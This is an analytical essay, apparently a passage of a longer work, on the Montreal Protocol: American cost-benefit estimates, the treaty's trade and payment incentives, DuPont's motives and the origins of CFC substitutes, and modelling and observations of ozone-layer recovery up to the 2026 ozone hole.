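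The United States did have a reason to want other countries to cut emissions too. The EPA expected emissions elsewhere to grow, especially in developing countries, and American cuts could not offset this growth for long. If the United States acted alone, the world would lose 10.4 percent of its ozone by 2050 instead of 15.7 percent, and 49 percent by 2100 instead of 50 percent.

The American cuts would have had little effect by 2100, so most of their $1,373 billion value must have come from delaying ozone loss. People who lived and died before the ozone layer collapsed would have had less ultraviolet exposure. In 2050 the cuts would have avoided about 38 percent of the loss that the treaty would have avoided, and their benefits were also about 38 percent of the treaty's. The match may be luck, but it is consistent with a calculation that gives the most weight to the nearer decades.

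The treaty was worth $2,202 billion more to Americans than acting alone, and the EPA expected it to cost them no more. This explains why the United States spent months persuading other countries to make cuts when it could profit from its own. It also fits the American position from 1983, when diplomats began asking other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, as the United States had already done. Americans would share the benefit, and foreign companies and consumers would pay for it.

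### How the treaty changed the sums for other countries

Other governments faced different costs and benefits. Britain earned significant foreign exchange from CFC exports, and a ban on CFC propellants would have cost Britain much more than it cost the United States. In the negotiations, the European Community wanted a freeze and the United States wanted cuts of 95 percent, and they compromised on a cut of 50 percent.

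Developing countries had stronger reasons to refuse. They used few CFCs but expected to need more as refrigerators spread. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Sunstein adds that skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so preventing it, the largest benefit in the American calculation, was worth less to many of these countries.

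The treaty altered the incentives in ways that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that a country's own cuts would cost it *c* and bring it a benefit of *b*, that other countries would pay it *f* for joining, and that staying outside would cost it *t* in lost trade. It gains by joining if

*b* + *f* + *t* > *c*

The benefit a country gets from other countries' cuts does not appear, because the country receives it whether or not it joins. For the United States, *b* was much larger than *c*, so it needed neither a payment nor a threat. For a poor country, *b* might be smaller than *c*, and the payment and the threat could make up the difference.

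The trade rules supplied *t*. Barrett explains in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that members could not trade ozone-depleting chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that had not joined. The negotiators also meant to ban goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts found this impractical and the members never adopted it. Jehn notes that as more producing countries joined, outsiders could barely obtain the chemicals.

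According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions because other governments believed that they would. Threats to restrict trade are often hard to believe, since the restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, but members had their own reason to carry out this one. If CFC factories moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call leakage, members would pay for cuts that did the ozone layer little good. The treaty also limited consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not close its own factories and buy the same CFCs abroad.

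The parties added payments in 1990, when they agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Through it, rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones, meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. Each donor's share follows the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. By 2009 donors had contributed more than $2.5 billion. Barrett argues that payments and threats work best together. The money left developing countries no worse off for joining, which made it fairer to threaten those that stayed out.

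Developing countries also received more time. Accounts of the schedule differ, so the figures here come from the text of the 1987 treaty. Article 2 froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then required it to fall to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and 50 percent below it from July 1998. Article 5 allowed developing countries to delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Sunstein describes this as ten years of permitted growth followed by a 50 percent reduction over the next ten, which is close but omits the intermediate steps. According to the EPA's *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, the American rules that put the treaty into effect required the same halving within ten years and a freeze within four years on halons, the related chemicals in some fire extinguishers.

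The treaty also backed its regular reviews with a voting rule. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. They must first try to agree unanimously, but if they fail, a large enough majority can adopt limits that bind every party. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

Barrett thinks this arrangement also changed what companies could expect to earn. The parties take advice from a technical panel whose members know the affected industries well. Once the panel identifies an alternative to a chemical, the parties can phase that chemical out. A company that invents a substitute can therefore expect regulators to create a market for it, which helps explain why DuPont wanted the controls to cover as many countries as possible.

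### Whether the analysis decided American policy

Sunstein repeated his argument in the *New York Times* in 2012, this time as advice on climate policy. Grundmann (2012) objected in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive part in the history of the treaty. As he tells it, the Reagan White House tried to prevent further regulation, using tactics that backfired, but a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, NOAA, UNEP and the State Department won strong controls. Chance also helped, for example when the German Greens entered parliament for the first time and the European Community's resistance weakened.

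Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's memoir. Grundmann recommends it for its account of the fight inside the administration, and Sunstein quotes Benedick's description of a study by the Council of Economic Advisers as a "major break" in that fight. The study found that the monetary value of preventing future skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimate.

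These accounts are compatible. A coalition trying to win an argument inside a government needs reasons its opponents will accept, and Reagan's advisers were more likely to accept an economic reason than an environmental one. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a set of talking points for a meeting held five days after Moore's memo, began by defining the objective as "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and went on to call the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". The council included the officials who had to settle the dispute, so the analysis reached them in time to inform their decision.

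Grundmann has a stronger case about where the American position came from. The United States was already pressing for deep cuts when the Council of Economic Advisers did its analysis, and the opponents Benedick describes were trying to reverse that position. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to support the "original position" of the United States. The calculation therefore helped save a policy that other people had made for other reasons, including the legal duty and the lawsuit that Pielke and Betsill emphasise. The EPA published the final version of its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) on 1 August 1988, nearly eleven months after the signing, so only the analysis's earlier estimates could have influenced the decision to sign.

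Sunstein's theory has more trouble with Europe than with Grundmann's objection. Most Europeans have light skin, so depletion on the scale the EPA projected would have caused more skin cancer there too. A British calculation like the American one would probably also have favoured controls, even with higher costs, but the British government protected Imperial Chemical Industries. Sunstein allows that the Europeans may not have understood their own costs and benefits. That is plausible, but it means his theory explains British policy by the interest of one company while explaining American policy by the national interest.

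Sunstein also counts the public's informal sense that spray cans were dispensable and skin cancer was frightening as a kind of cost-benefit judgment. Jehn attributes early action in countries such as Norway, Sweden and Canada to pressure from worried citizens, and Sunstein could cite those countries as support for his theory on the same grounds. If nearly any popular concern qualifies, the theory becomes difficult to test. It is more useful as a narrower claim about the estimates available to officials.

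Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who served in the US government from 1992 to 2001, argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle deep uncertainty, put a price on everything that matters or provide a defensible discount rate over very long periods. He adds that American positions emerge from bargaining among agencies with different duties, and that no commonly accepted set of figures had much influence on policy toward Kyoto. He is writing about climate policy and says that the uncertainty about ozone was far smaller, but some of his points apply to ozone too, especially the one about discounting. Even so, an error in the method would have to be very large to overturn a ratio of 65 to one, whereas the estimated costs and benefits of climate policy were close enough for modest changes in assumptions to matter.

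Orszag and Dinan make a related criticism in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. They agree that governments respond to domestic costs and benefits, but object that estimates of average damage give too little weight to unlikely catastrophes. They too were writing about climate, but their criticism strengthens the case for ozone controls because the EPA's ozone figures also left out the risk of another surprise like the Antarctic hole.

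### Whether countries would have cut CFCs without a treaty

If many countries stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if they acted alone, the treaty may have recorded what they would have done anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this possibility with data on CFC cuts in the late 1980s. Every country shares the benefit of any one country's cuts. Economic theory predicts that countries acting separately will still make some cuts, each stopping when a further cut would cost it more than it gains, and that richer countries will cut more. After allowing for differences in national preferences, Murdoch and Sandler found that cuts did rise with national income, almost in a straight line.

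In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), an earlier version of their work, Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Sunstein cites their work to support his view that many countries had selfish reasons to cut. But if the treaty was symbolic, it would not have been worth $2,202 billion to anybody, which would weaken the rest of his argument.

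Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emissions figures were estimates made to fill gaps in the data. These estimates overstated the cuts that countries had reported to UNEP, and the method used to produce them seems to have created a link between cuts and income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the straight-line relationship no longer held. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the right data, because policymakers at the time could respond only to the information they had. This is a fair defence of a theory about what governments believed, but the figures countries reported themselves are better evidence of how much they cut.

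Even accurate figures for the late 1980s could not show what countries would have done without the prospect of a treaty, because governments were already negotiating and companies that expected controls had reason to act early. Sunstein acknowledges this possibility in a footnote. Not every country that stayed out did so to benefit from other countries' cuts. In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) examined which countries ratified the treaty and rejected such free riding as an explanation.

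Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. They measured how CFC production changed as incomes rose in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the treaty entered into force. Production grew with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then fell. Most of the world's people lived in countries well below that level. Extending this pattern, they projected that world production would have tripled over fifty years.

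A projection that long, from thirteen years of data, may be far off. Some of the early fall in rich countries also came from spray-can bans, which poorer countries might have copied sooner than their incomes alone would suggest. But the result agrees with the EPA's projection that action by the United States alone would have left the world with 49 percent less ozone by 2100. Rich countries could benefit from their own cuts for several decades, but they needed the treaty because the growth in CFCs was going to come from other countries. The same estimate implies that developing countries bore the greatest costs of the treaty, since they gave up the most future production. The Multilateral Fund and the extra ten years to comply had to make that loss acceptable to them.

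## Whether CFC substitutes were cheap before the rules or because of them

The cost of the Montreal Protocol depended on what could replace CFCs, and in 1987 many replacements were not yet on sale. Some writers, including Sunstein, hold that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives, which would mean that industry had half solved the problem before governments regulated it. Others believe that the rules forced companies to develop substitutes they would otherwise have left in the laboratory. If the first account is right, people act on a warning only once a cheap remedy exists. The evidence differs from one use of CFCs to another.

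### Spray cans

Cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans existed from the start. A manufacturer could use a hydrocarbon gas as the propellant, or sell deodorant as a stick, a cream or a pump spray. According to Andersen and colleagues, these alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led the country's switch away from CFCs.

After Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in 1975, other large consumer goods companies followed without waiting for the federal ban, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). The market changed too quickly for DuPont to introduce a less harmful propellant of its own.

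But low prices were not enough to make European companies switch. After the American ban, they sold CFC-free sprays in the United States but kept using CFCs elsewhere and denied that alternatives were available. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does.

The European industry changed course within two years of the treaty. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the industry first hoped for a new chemical that would work in its existing factories. Then Johnson Wax and another firm began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, and the rest of the industry moved to hydrocarbons, which required new equipment but turned out cheaper than the chemical industry's alternative. Europeans could have switched ten years earlier, so the treaty and the advertising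 must have given them a reason to switch that the low price had not.

### Why DuPont stopped looking for substitutes

Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder, because the fluid inside them has to evaporate at a low temperature without poisoning anyone or catching fire. The obvious candidates were molecules built like CFCs but with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does less harm to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine, though HFCs warm the climate.

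Dugoua (2021) points out in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* that chemists had known about molecules that could replace CFCs since the 1930s. They still had to learn which ones were toxic, how each would behave in working equipment and how to make them cheaply in bulk.

DuPont spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s. Pielke notes that the company identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement for CFC-12, in 1976 and patented a way to manufacture it in 1980. DuPont and the other manufacturers stopped their research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The threat of regulation was also fading,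 since Reagan had taken office and scientists had lowered their forecasts of ozone loss.

CFCs had meanwhile become a poor business. The loss of the American spray-can market left factories with excess capacity, and DuPont had to offer large customers heavy discounts. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market to the ban, while European producers kept their spray-can sales.

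### Why DuPont supported a limit

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the ozone forecasts in light of current production. Other uses of CFCs had already made up for the lost demand from spray cans, and DuPont expected sales to keep growing by several percent a year. Under almost every scenario they tested, such growth would cause significant ozone loss. They concluded that the industry should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to endorse international controls in September 1986, then announced its own support.

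European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe suggest a more ordinary commercial motive. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, yet earned little from the two main CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They would also face less competition, because each required difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. But hardly anyone would buy them until governments restricted CFCs.

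The CFC industry was already small. A former Dutch environment minister counted only 38 companies in the world that made CFCs, according to a 1988 magazine story quoted in a reader's comment on Pielke's essay. He thought you could put them all in one room and talk to them. Maxwell and Briscoe expected fewer than half a dozen major producers to gain from the new market.

Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of what they were buying. Suppose that a refrigerator sells for $500 and contains one kilogram of CFCs, counting both the cooling circuit and the insulating foam. Andersen and colleagues put the price of CFCs in 1987 at between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram, so take $1.50. The chemical's share of the refrigerator's price, *s*, is then 0.3 percent. If a substitute costs *k* times as much and the manufacturer passes on only the extra cost, the price of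 the refrigerator rises by

*s* × (*k* − 1)

If the substitute costs five times as much as the CFC, the refrigerator's price rises by 0.3 percent × 4, or 1.2 percent, which is $6. If it costs ten times as much, the price rises by 2.7 percent, or $13.50. Few people would choose a different refrigerator over a difference that small. At ten times the price, the chemical company would receive $15 per refrigerator instead of $1.50, so it could sell half as many kilograms and still take in five times the revenue. A team of experts working for the EPA estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs to produce. Part of the extra revenue would cover those higher production costs, and some of the rest may have been profit.

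The example leaves out the cost of redesigning compressors and keeping old equipment running, which was probably larger than the extra cost of the substitute. Lieberman estimated a total cost of at least $445 per American household over a decade. If the substitute cost ten times as much as CFCs, that would cover the extra price of about 33 kilograms. No ordinary household needed nearly that much, so most of the estimate must be for other costs.

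DuPont's managers maintained that they had based their decision on the science. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and as soon as the panel reported in March 1988, he and Steed advised the company to cut CFC production. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont executive, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect "one time that week". This may well be true, but the company had understood the commercial implications since 1986. It was also thinking about its reputation. A vice president argued that rivals would announce first if DuPont did not.

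The decision to stop making CFCs was fairly easy for a company that got only 2 percent of its revenue from them in 1987. At Hoechst, the largest German producer, the figure was 0.5 percent, and the company was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones. Hoechst planned to stop by 1995 and did so in 1994, before any other chemical company.

Falkner doubts that the producers saw the treaty as a good outcome, since they had fought regulation for more than ten years and switching was very expensive. His view is easier to reconcile with the profit motive if DuPont was comparing the treaty with stricter American law rather than with no rules. EPA officials wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, and DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty that halved production and also bound European competitors was a compromise DuPont could tolerate, with the new market for substitutes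 as compensation.

### Industries that found their own substitutes

DuPont also hoped to sell a replacement to electronics manufacturers, who cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 after soldering them. Chemical companies warned that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than the other common CFCs. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents.

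In January 1988, AT&T told a conference in Washington that it had developed a water-based process that cleaned as well as CFC-113. That year it also announced, with a Florida company named Petroferm, that a naturally derived product could do the job. Petroferm was an unlikely rival to DuPont. One of its leading researchers had previously worked mostly on problems for the petroleum business, according to Frieherr, in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*

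Other engineers removed the need for cleaning. Flux helps solder stick, but the usual flux, made from pine trees, leaves a corrosive residue on the board. Engineers at a Ford plant in São Paulo had made a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating. Their work helped inspire "no-clean" soldering, in which the manufacturer leaves the harmless residue on the board.

World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 percent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Maxwell and Briscoe say this undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The environmental manager of an electronics company told them that the company had not waited for DuPont because "the writing was on the wall" and it preferred to move at its own pace.

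Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners did wait, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They blamed technical barriers, but Falkner also blames their close relationship with the chemical companies, which electronics firms did not have. Cooling manufacturers had rejected hydrocarbons as a refrigerant before 1992, when the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators. By 1996, hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market.

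Hydrocarbons replaced CFCs in some uses but not all. They are flammable, and American safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States. Most large commercial systems continued to rely on HCFCs and HFCs. But looking only for a chemical that resembled CFCs made the problem seem harder than it was. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had gone to other fluorine-based chemicals. In the other 85 percent, people had adopted different technologies, prevented leaks or done without the product.

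### Why the forecasts were too low

Edward Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares early estimates of how far CFC use could be cut with what happened later. In 1979, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the United States could cut its use by at most 25 percent, whatever it was willing to pay. A National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 percent. In 1989, a panel of experts working under the Montreal Protocol concluded that existing technology would allow a cut of more than 95 percent by 2000. Developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

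The 1979 estimates were more reasonable than they look. American companies had already made the easiest cut by removing CFCs from most spray cans, and water-based cleaning and HFC-134a were not ready. But the researchers depended on surveys, interviews and a few participants from an industry that opposed controls, and people who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to dispute the industry's claims.

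Parson thinks this problem is common. The people who know best whether a company can do without a chemical usually work for that company, which has no reason to lend them to a regulator. They will stay away, give vague answers or defend the company's current practices.

In 1988 the treaty's members set up a technology panel that got around this. Its organisers divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and spray cans, and recruited most of the experts from companies that used the chemicals. They at first excluded the CFC producers, whom the negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction, but admitted them after the first assessment. The groups could choose their own members and publish their findings without political approval.

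Companies sent good engineers to the panel because they needed help. Governments had already agreed to halve CFCs, which worried American users in particular because they had little spray-can use left to cut. In the panel's working groups, engineers from competing firms could solve problems together without breaking competition law, and they learned which technologies were likely to sell. Parson writes that when firms still believed they could block further controls, they did not participate seriously and the reports were weak.

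Companies could have used the panel to promote their own products or protect their old ones, so the organisers chose members with overlapping knowledge but conflicting interests. Someone selling a new solvent had a reason to exaggerate how quickly others could adopt it, while someone who would have to pay for it had a reason to object. Both understood the chemistry well enough to catch a false claim.

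The experts also changed the industries they were assessing. The group on halons, which are used to extinguish fires, included Gary Taylor and Thomas Morehouse. Taylor chaired the committee that set American standards for halon use, and Morehouse managed the US Air Force's halon phase-out. Andersen and colleagues say that 90 percent of halon emissions came from testing and training. The two men organised research and demonstrations to show that these emissions could be stopped. Governments then ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended production of any other ozone-depleting chemical.

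Andersen helped run these panels, and Parson was recommending the same approach for climate change, so both had reasons to praise them. But the panels' forecasts were fairly accurate. In 1991, the technology experts predicted that CFC consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years before the treaty required it, and that nearly all of it could end between 1995 and 1997. Parson says their judgments of what was possible were usually accurate or slightly too cautious.

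### Whether substitutes or regulation came first

Pielke emphasises that substitutes made regulation politically easier. DuPont already had HFC-134a, and by 1988 the head of its Freon division was talking about an opportunity for "a billion-pound market". Pielke is therefore not surprised that DuPont supported regulation.

Dugoua used American patents to test the opposite view, that regulation produced the substitutes. She listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted the patents that mentioned each one. She compared them with 28 industrial chemicals that had similar uses and earlier patenting trends but no connection to ozone. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year, with almost no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase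 of nearly 400 percent.

That figure counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions. Dugoua also counted each patent only once and compared the total with patent counts for a weighted mix of other chemicals, chosen to match the substitutes' trend before the treaty. This method gives a smaller increase, about 135 percent. Both methods show research accelerating after the treaty, but 135 percent is probably the safer figure because about two-fifths of the patents mention more than one substitute.

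Dugoua argues that if companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until there was a market, they would have filed a burst of patents immediately after the signing, to stop competitors from claiming the same inventions. The number of patents instead rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. DuPont's record fits this pattern. It had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989 and introduced its first commercial blends in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. In the peer-reviewed version of her study, published in 2025, Dugoua rejects the common belief that substitutes were readily available.

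The patent data do not isolate the treaty's effect from that of other events around the same time. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings and DuPont's phase-out announcement came six months after the signing, and both gave companies reason to believe that CFCs had no future. DuPont had revived its research in 1986, so the threat of rules was having some effect before the treaty was signed. The data also leave out water, hydrocarbons and no-clean soldering, which were among the most successful substitutes. They are good evidence that regulation, or the expectation of it, drove the search for new chemicals, but weaker evidence about substitutes in general.

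In *Ozone Discourses*, which Pielke quotes, the political scientist Karen Litfin calls the relationship between regulation and substitutes a "chicken-and-egg situation". Without regulation there could be no substitutes, but many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes. Pielke agrees with her, so his disagreement with Dugoua is partly one of emphasis. To agree to the first cuts, governments and companies needed only to believe that someone could develop substitutes in time at a bearable price, and the abandoned research of the 1970s gave them grounds to believe this. DuPont's $70 million had not produced a refrigerant anyone would buy, but it allowed the industry to concede in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years.

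Dugoua explains how a modest treaty could then lead to an ambitious one. In 1987, governments agreed to a cut that the industry expected to manage with enough investment. Because the treaty restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, companies believed the limits would last, so they invested. The new technology made further cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree to a complete phase-out in 1990. Car manufacturers also jointly announced, before anyone was producing HFC-134a commercially, that they would adopt it as soon as they could get it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build factories.

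A CFC substitute counted as cheap if buyers could absorb its price once everyone had to pay it, even if it cost more than CFCs. The substitutes available for spray cans in the 1970s were cheaper than CFCs, but most of Europe still ignored them until it had a treaty.

### Who lost

Small CFC producers, especially those in developing countries, were the clearest losers because they could not afford to develop the new chemicals. They had little power to stop the treaty. The large producers protected themselves further in 1990, when governments refused to make them license their technology.

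Even the companies expected to gain did worse than they had planned. Congress put a windfall profits tax on CFCs in 1990, which took some of the extra money DuPont might have made as supplies shrank. Congress also limited HCFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. In Germany, Hoechst lost much of the market it had expected for HFC-134a to hydrocarbon refrigerators.

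Producers were divided over HCFCs. DuPont and the French company Atochem invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while the British company ICI concentrated on HFCs and told its government that an early switch to them was feasible. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs sooner than the United States did, a near reversal of their positions on CFCs. In 1992, the American delegation won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. Companies that stood to lose from a second substitution got more time, much as CFC producers had in 1987.

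People with old equipment also lost. American car makers complained that 140 million cars would need CFCs to keep their air conditioning working, while DuPont planned to stop production in 1994. The government had been urging a faster phase-out, but it asked DuPont to continue for another year. Car owners far outnumbered CFC producers and had votes, but they wanted CFCs for cars already on the road, and the government could give them that without abandoning the phase-out.

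## What the ozone treaty prevented and what it left undone

The Ozone Secretariat of the Montreal Protocol reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers. But the ozone hole still opens over Antarctica every year, and a few weeks before the report it had been the largest in a decade. Whether governments acted in time depends on how much ozone the world would have lost without the treaty, and on whether the treaty is why the ozone layer is now recovering.

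### The world without a treaty

Scientists estimate what the treaty prevented by running a computer model of the atmosphere twice and comparing the results. In one run, ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs rise and fall as they have under the treaty. In the other, which scientists call the "world avoided", companies make more of them every year. The model has to calculate winds, temperature, sunlight and chemical reactions together because they affect one another. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools the air, which changes the winds and can produce more of the clouds on which chlorine becomes reactive.

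Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3 percent a year. Ozone in that world fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065. Severe polar losses lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero in five years, once the air was cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

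These results depend on the growth rate. At 3 percent a year, production more than quadruples in fifty years. Swanson and Mason projected that it would have tripled, which implies growth of about 2.2 percent a year. At that rate from 1987, production would take until the early 2090s to reach the level it reaches in 2065 at 3 percent. A lower rate would probably have delayed the collapse by a few decades without preventing it.

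Without the treaty, governments would surely have restricted CFCs at some point as ozone disappeared over their own cities, and some had reason to do so even if others didn't. The simulation compares the treaty with a world that leaves CFCs unrestricted for most of a century, so it overstates what the treaty achieved. But CFCs last so long in the air that a late reaction would still have left decades of damage.

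Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added plants to the calculation, again assuming that CFCs grew by 3 percent a year. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, which then take less carbon dioxide out of the air. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, and that the extra carbon dioxide would have warmed the world by 0.5 to 1.0°C. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and would have added about 1.7°C directly. Adding a middle estimate of 0.8°C for the effect on plants brings the warming avoided by 2100 to about 2.5°C.

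The plant estimate is the weaker part because it extrapolates from experiments, most of which used far lower ultraviolet levels. A UN Environment Programme speech, published by EIN Presswire as *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, repeats the 0.5 to 1.0°C range without mentioning this extrapolation or the growth assumption. It also credits the treaty with preventing around two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

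### Evidence that the ozone layer is recovering

*Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* (2016) gave the first strong evidence of recovery over Antarctica. Most researchers had looked for recovery in October, when the hole is usually at its worst. Susan Solomon, who had helped to identify the cause of the hole, and her colleagues looked at September, when the hole is still opening and its growth depends more on chlorine and less on the weather. They found that since 2000, September ozone had increased and the hole had shrunk by more than four million square kilometres, and they attributed over half of the shrinkage to falling chlorine. They traced the record October hole of 2015, which had looked like evidence against recovery, to the eruption of Calbuco, a volcano in Chile. Volcanic particles give chlorine more surfaces to react on.

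A run of mild winters could shrink the Antarctic ozone hole, so a smaller hole alone doesn't show that the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals is working. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Wang, Solomon and colleagues tested for the effect of that decline with a method from climate research. They used models to predict how ozone should change at each height and in each month as the chemicals declined, and compared this with the changes that arise from natural variation alone. Satellite measurements since 2005 fitted the predicted pattern, and by 2018 the team could attribute the recovery to falling chemicals with 95 percent confidence. The pattern is better evidence than the size of the hole because mild winters would be unlikely to produce it.

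The two most recent ozone holes were very different. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At the hole's worst, Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest since satellite records began in 1979. The figures for 2025 below come from IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), which reports NASA and NOAA measurements.

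| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.9 million km² | 27.1 million km² |
| Extra area if chemicals were still at their level in 2000 | more than 2.6 million km² | 2.6 to 5.2 million km² |

The hole's average area grew by 6.3 million square kilometres in a single year, more than the total reduction that Newman credits to a quarter-century of falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. The size of one year's hole is therefore poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. In 2026, unusually weak weather systems in the lower atmosphere left the ring of wind around Antarctica larger than normal, which also enlarged the area cold enough for rapid ozone loss. The hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) gives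 a minimum of 105 Dobson units over the South Pole, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006.

Newman also told NOAA that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which he takes as a sign of healing. The last two seasons don't fit this pattern well. WMO describes a relatively early start in 2025, and Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again as area increases above average* (2026) reports that the European monitoring service Copernicus found the 2026 hole passed 15 million square kilometres slightly earlier than average. Two seasons don't cancel a longer trend, but a better reason for confidence is that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* (2026) reports that WMO thinks a series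 of large holes from 2020 to 2023 was most likely natural variation.

### When recovery should be complete

Scientists usually define recovery as a return to the ozone levels of 1980. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world.

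The next assessment may change these dates. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page, the full report is due at the end of 2026 and its executive summary slightly earlier, so the 2022 assessment remains the latest complete one. Some news reports already give a later date for Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term* (2026) gives "by the 2070s", without a reason.

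### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

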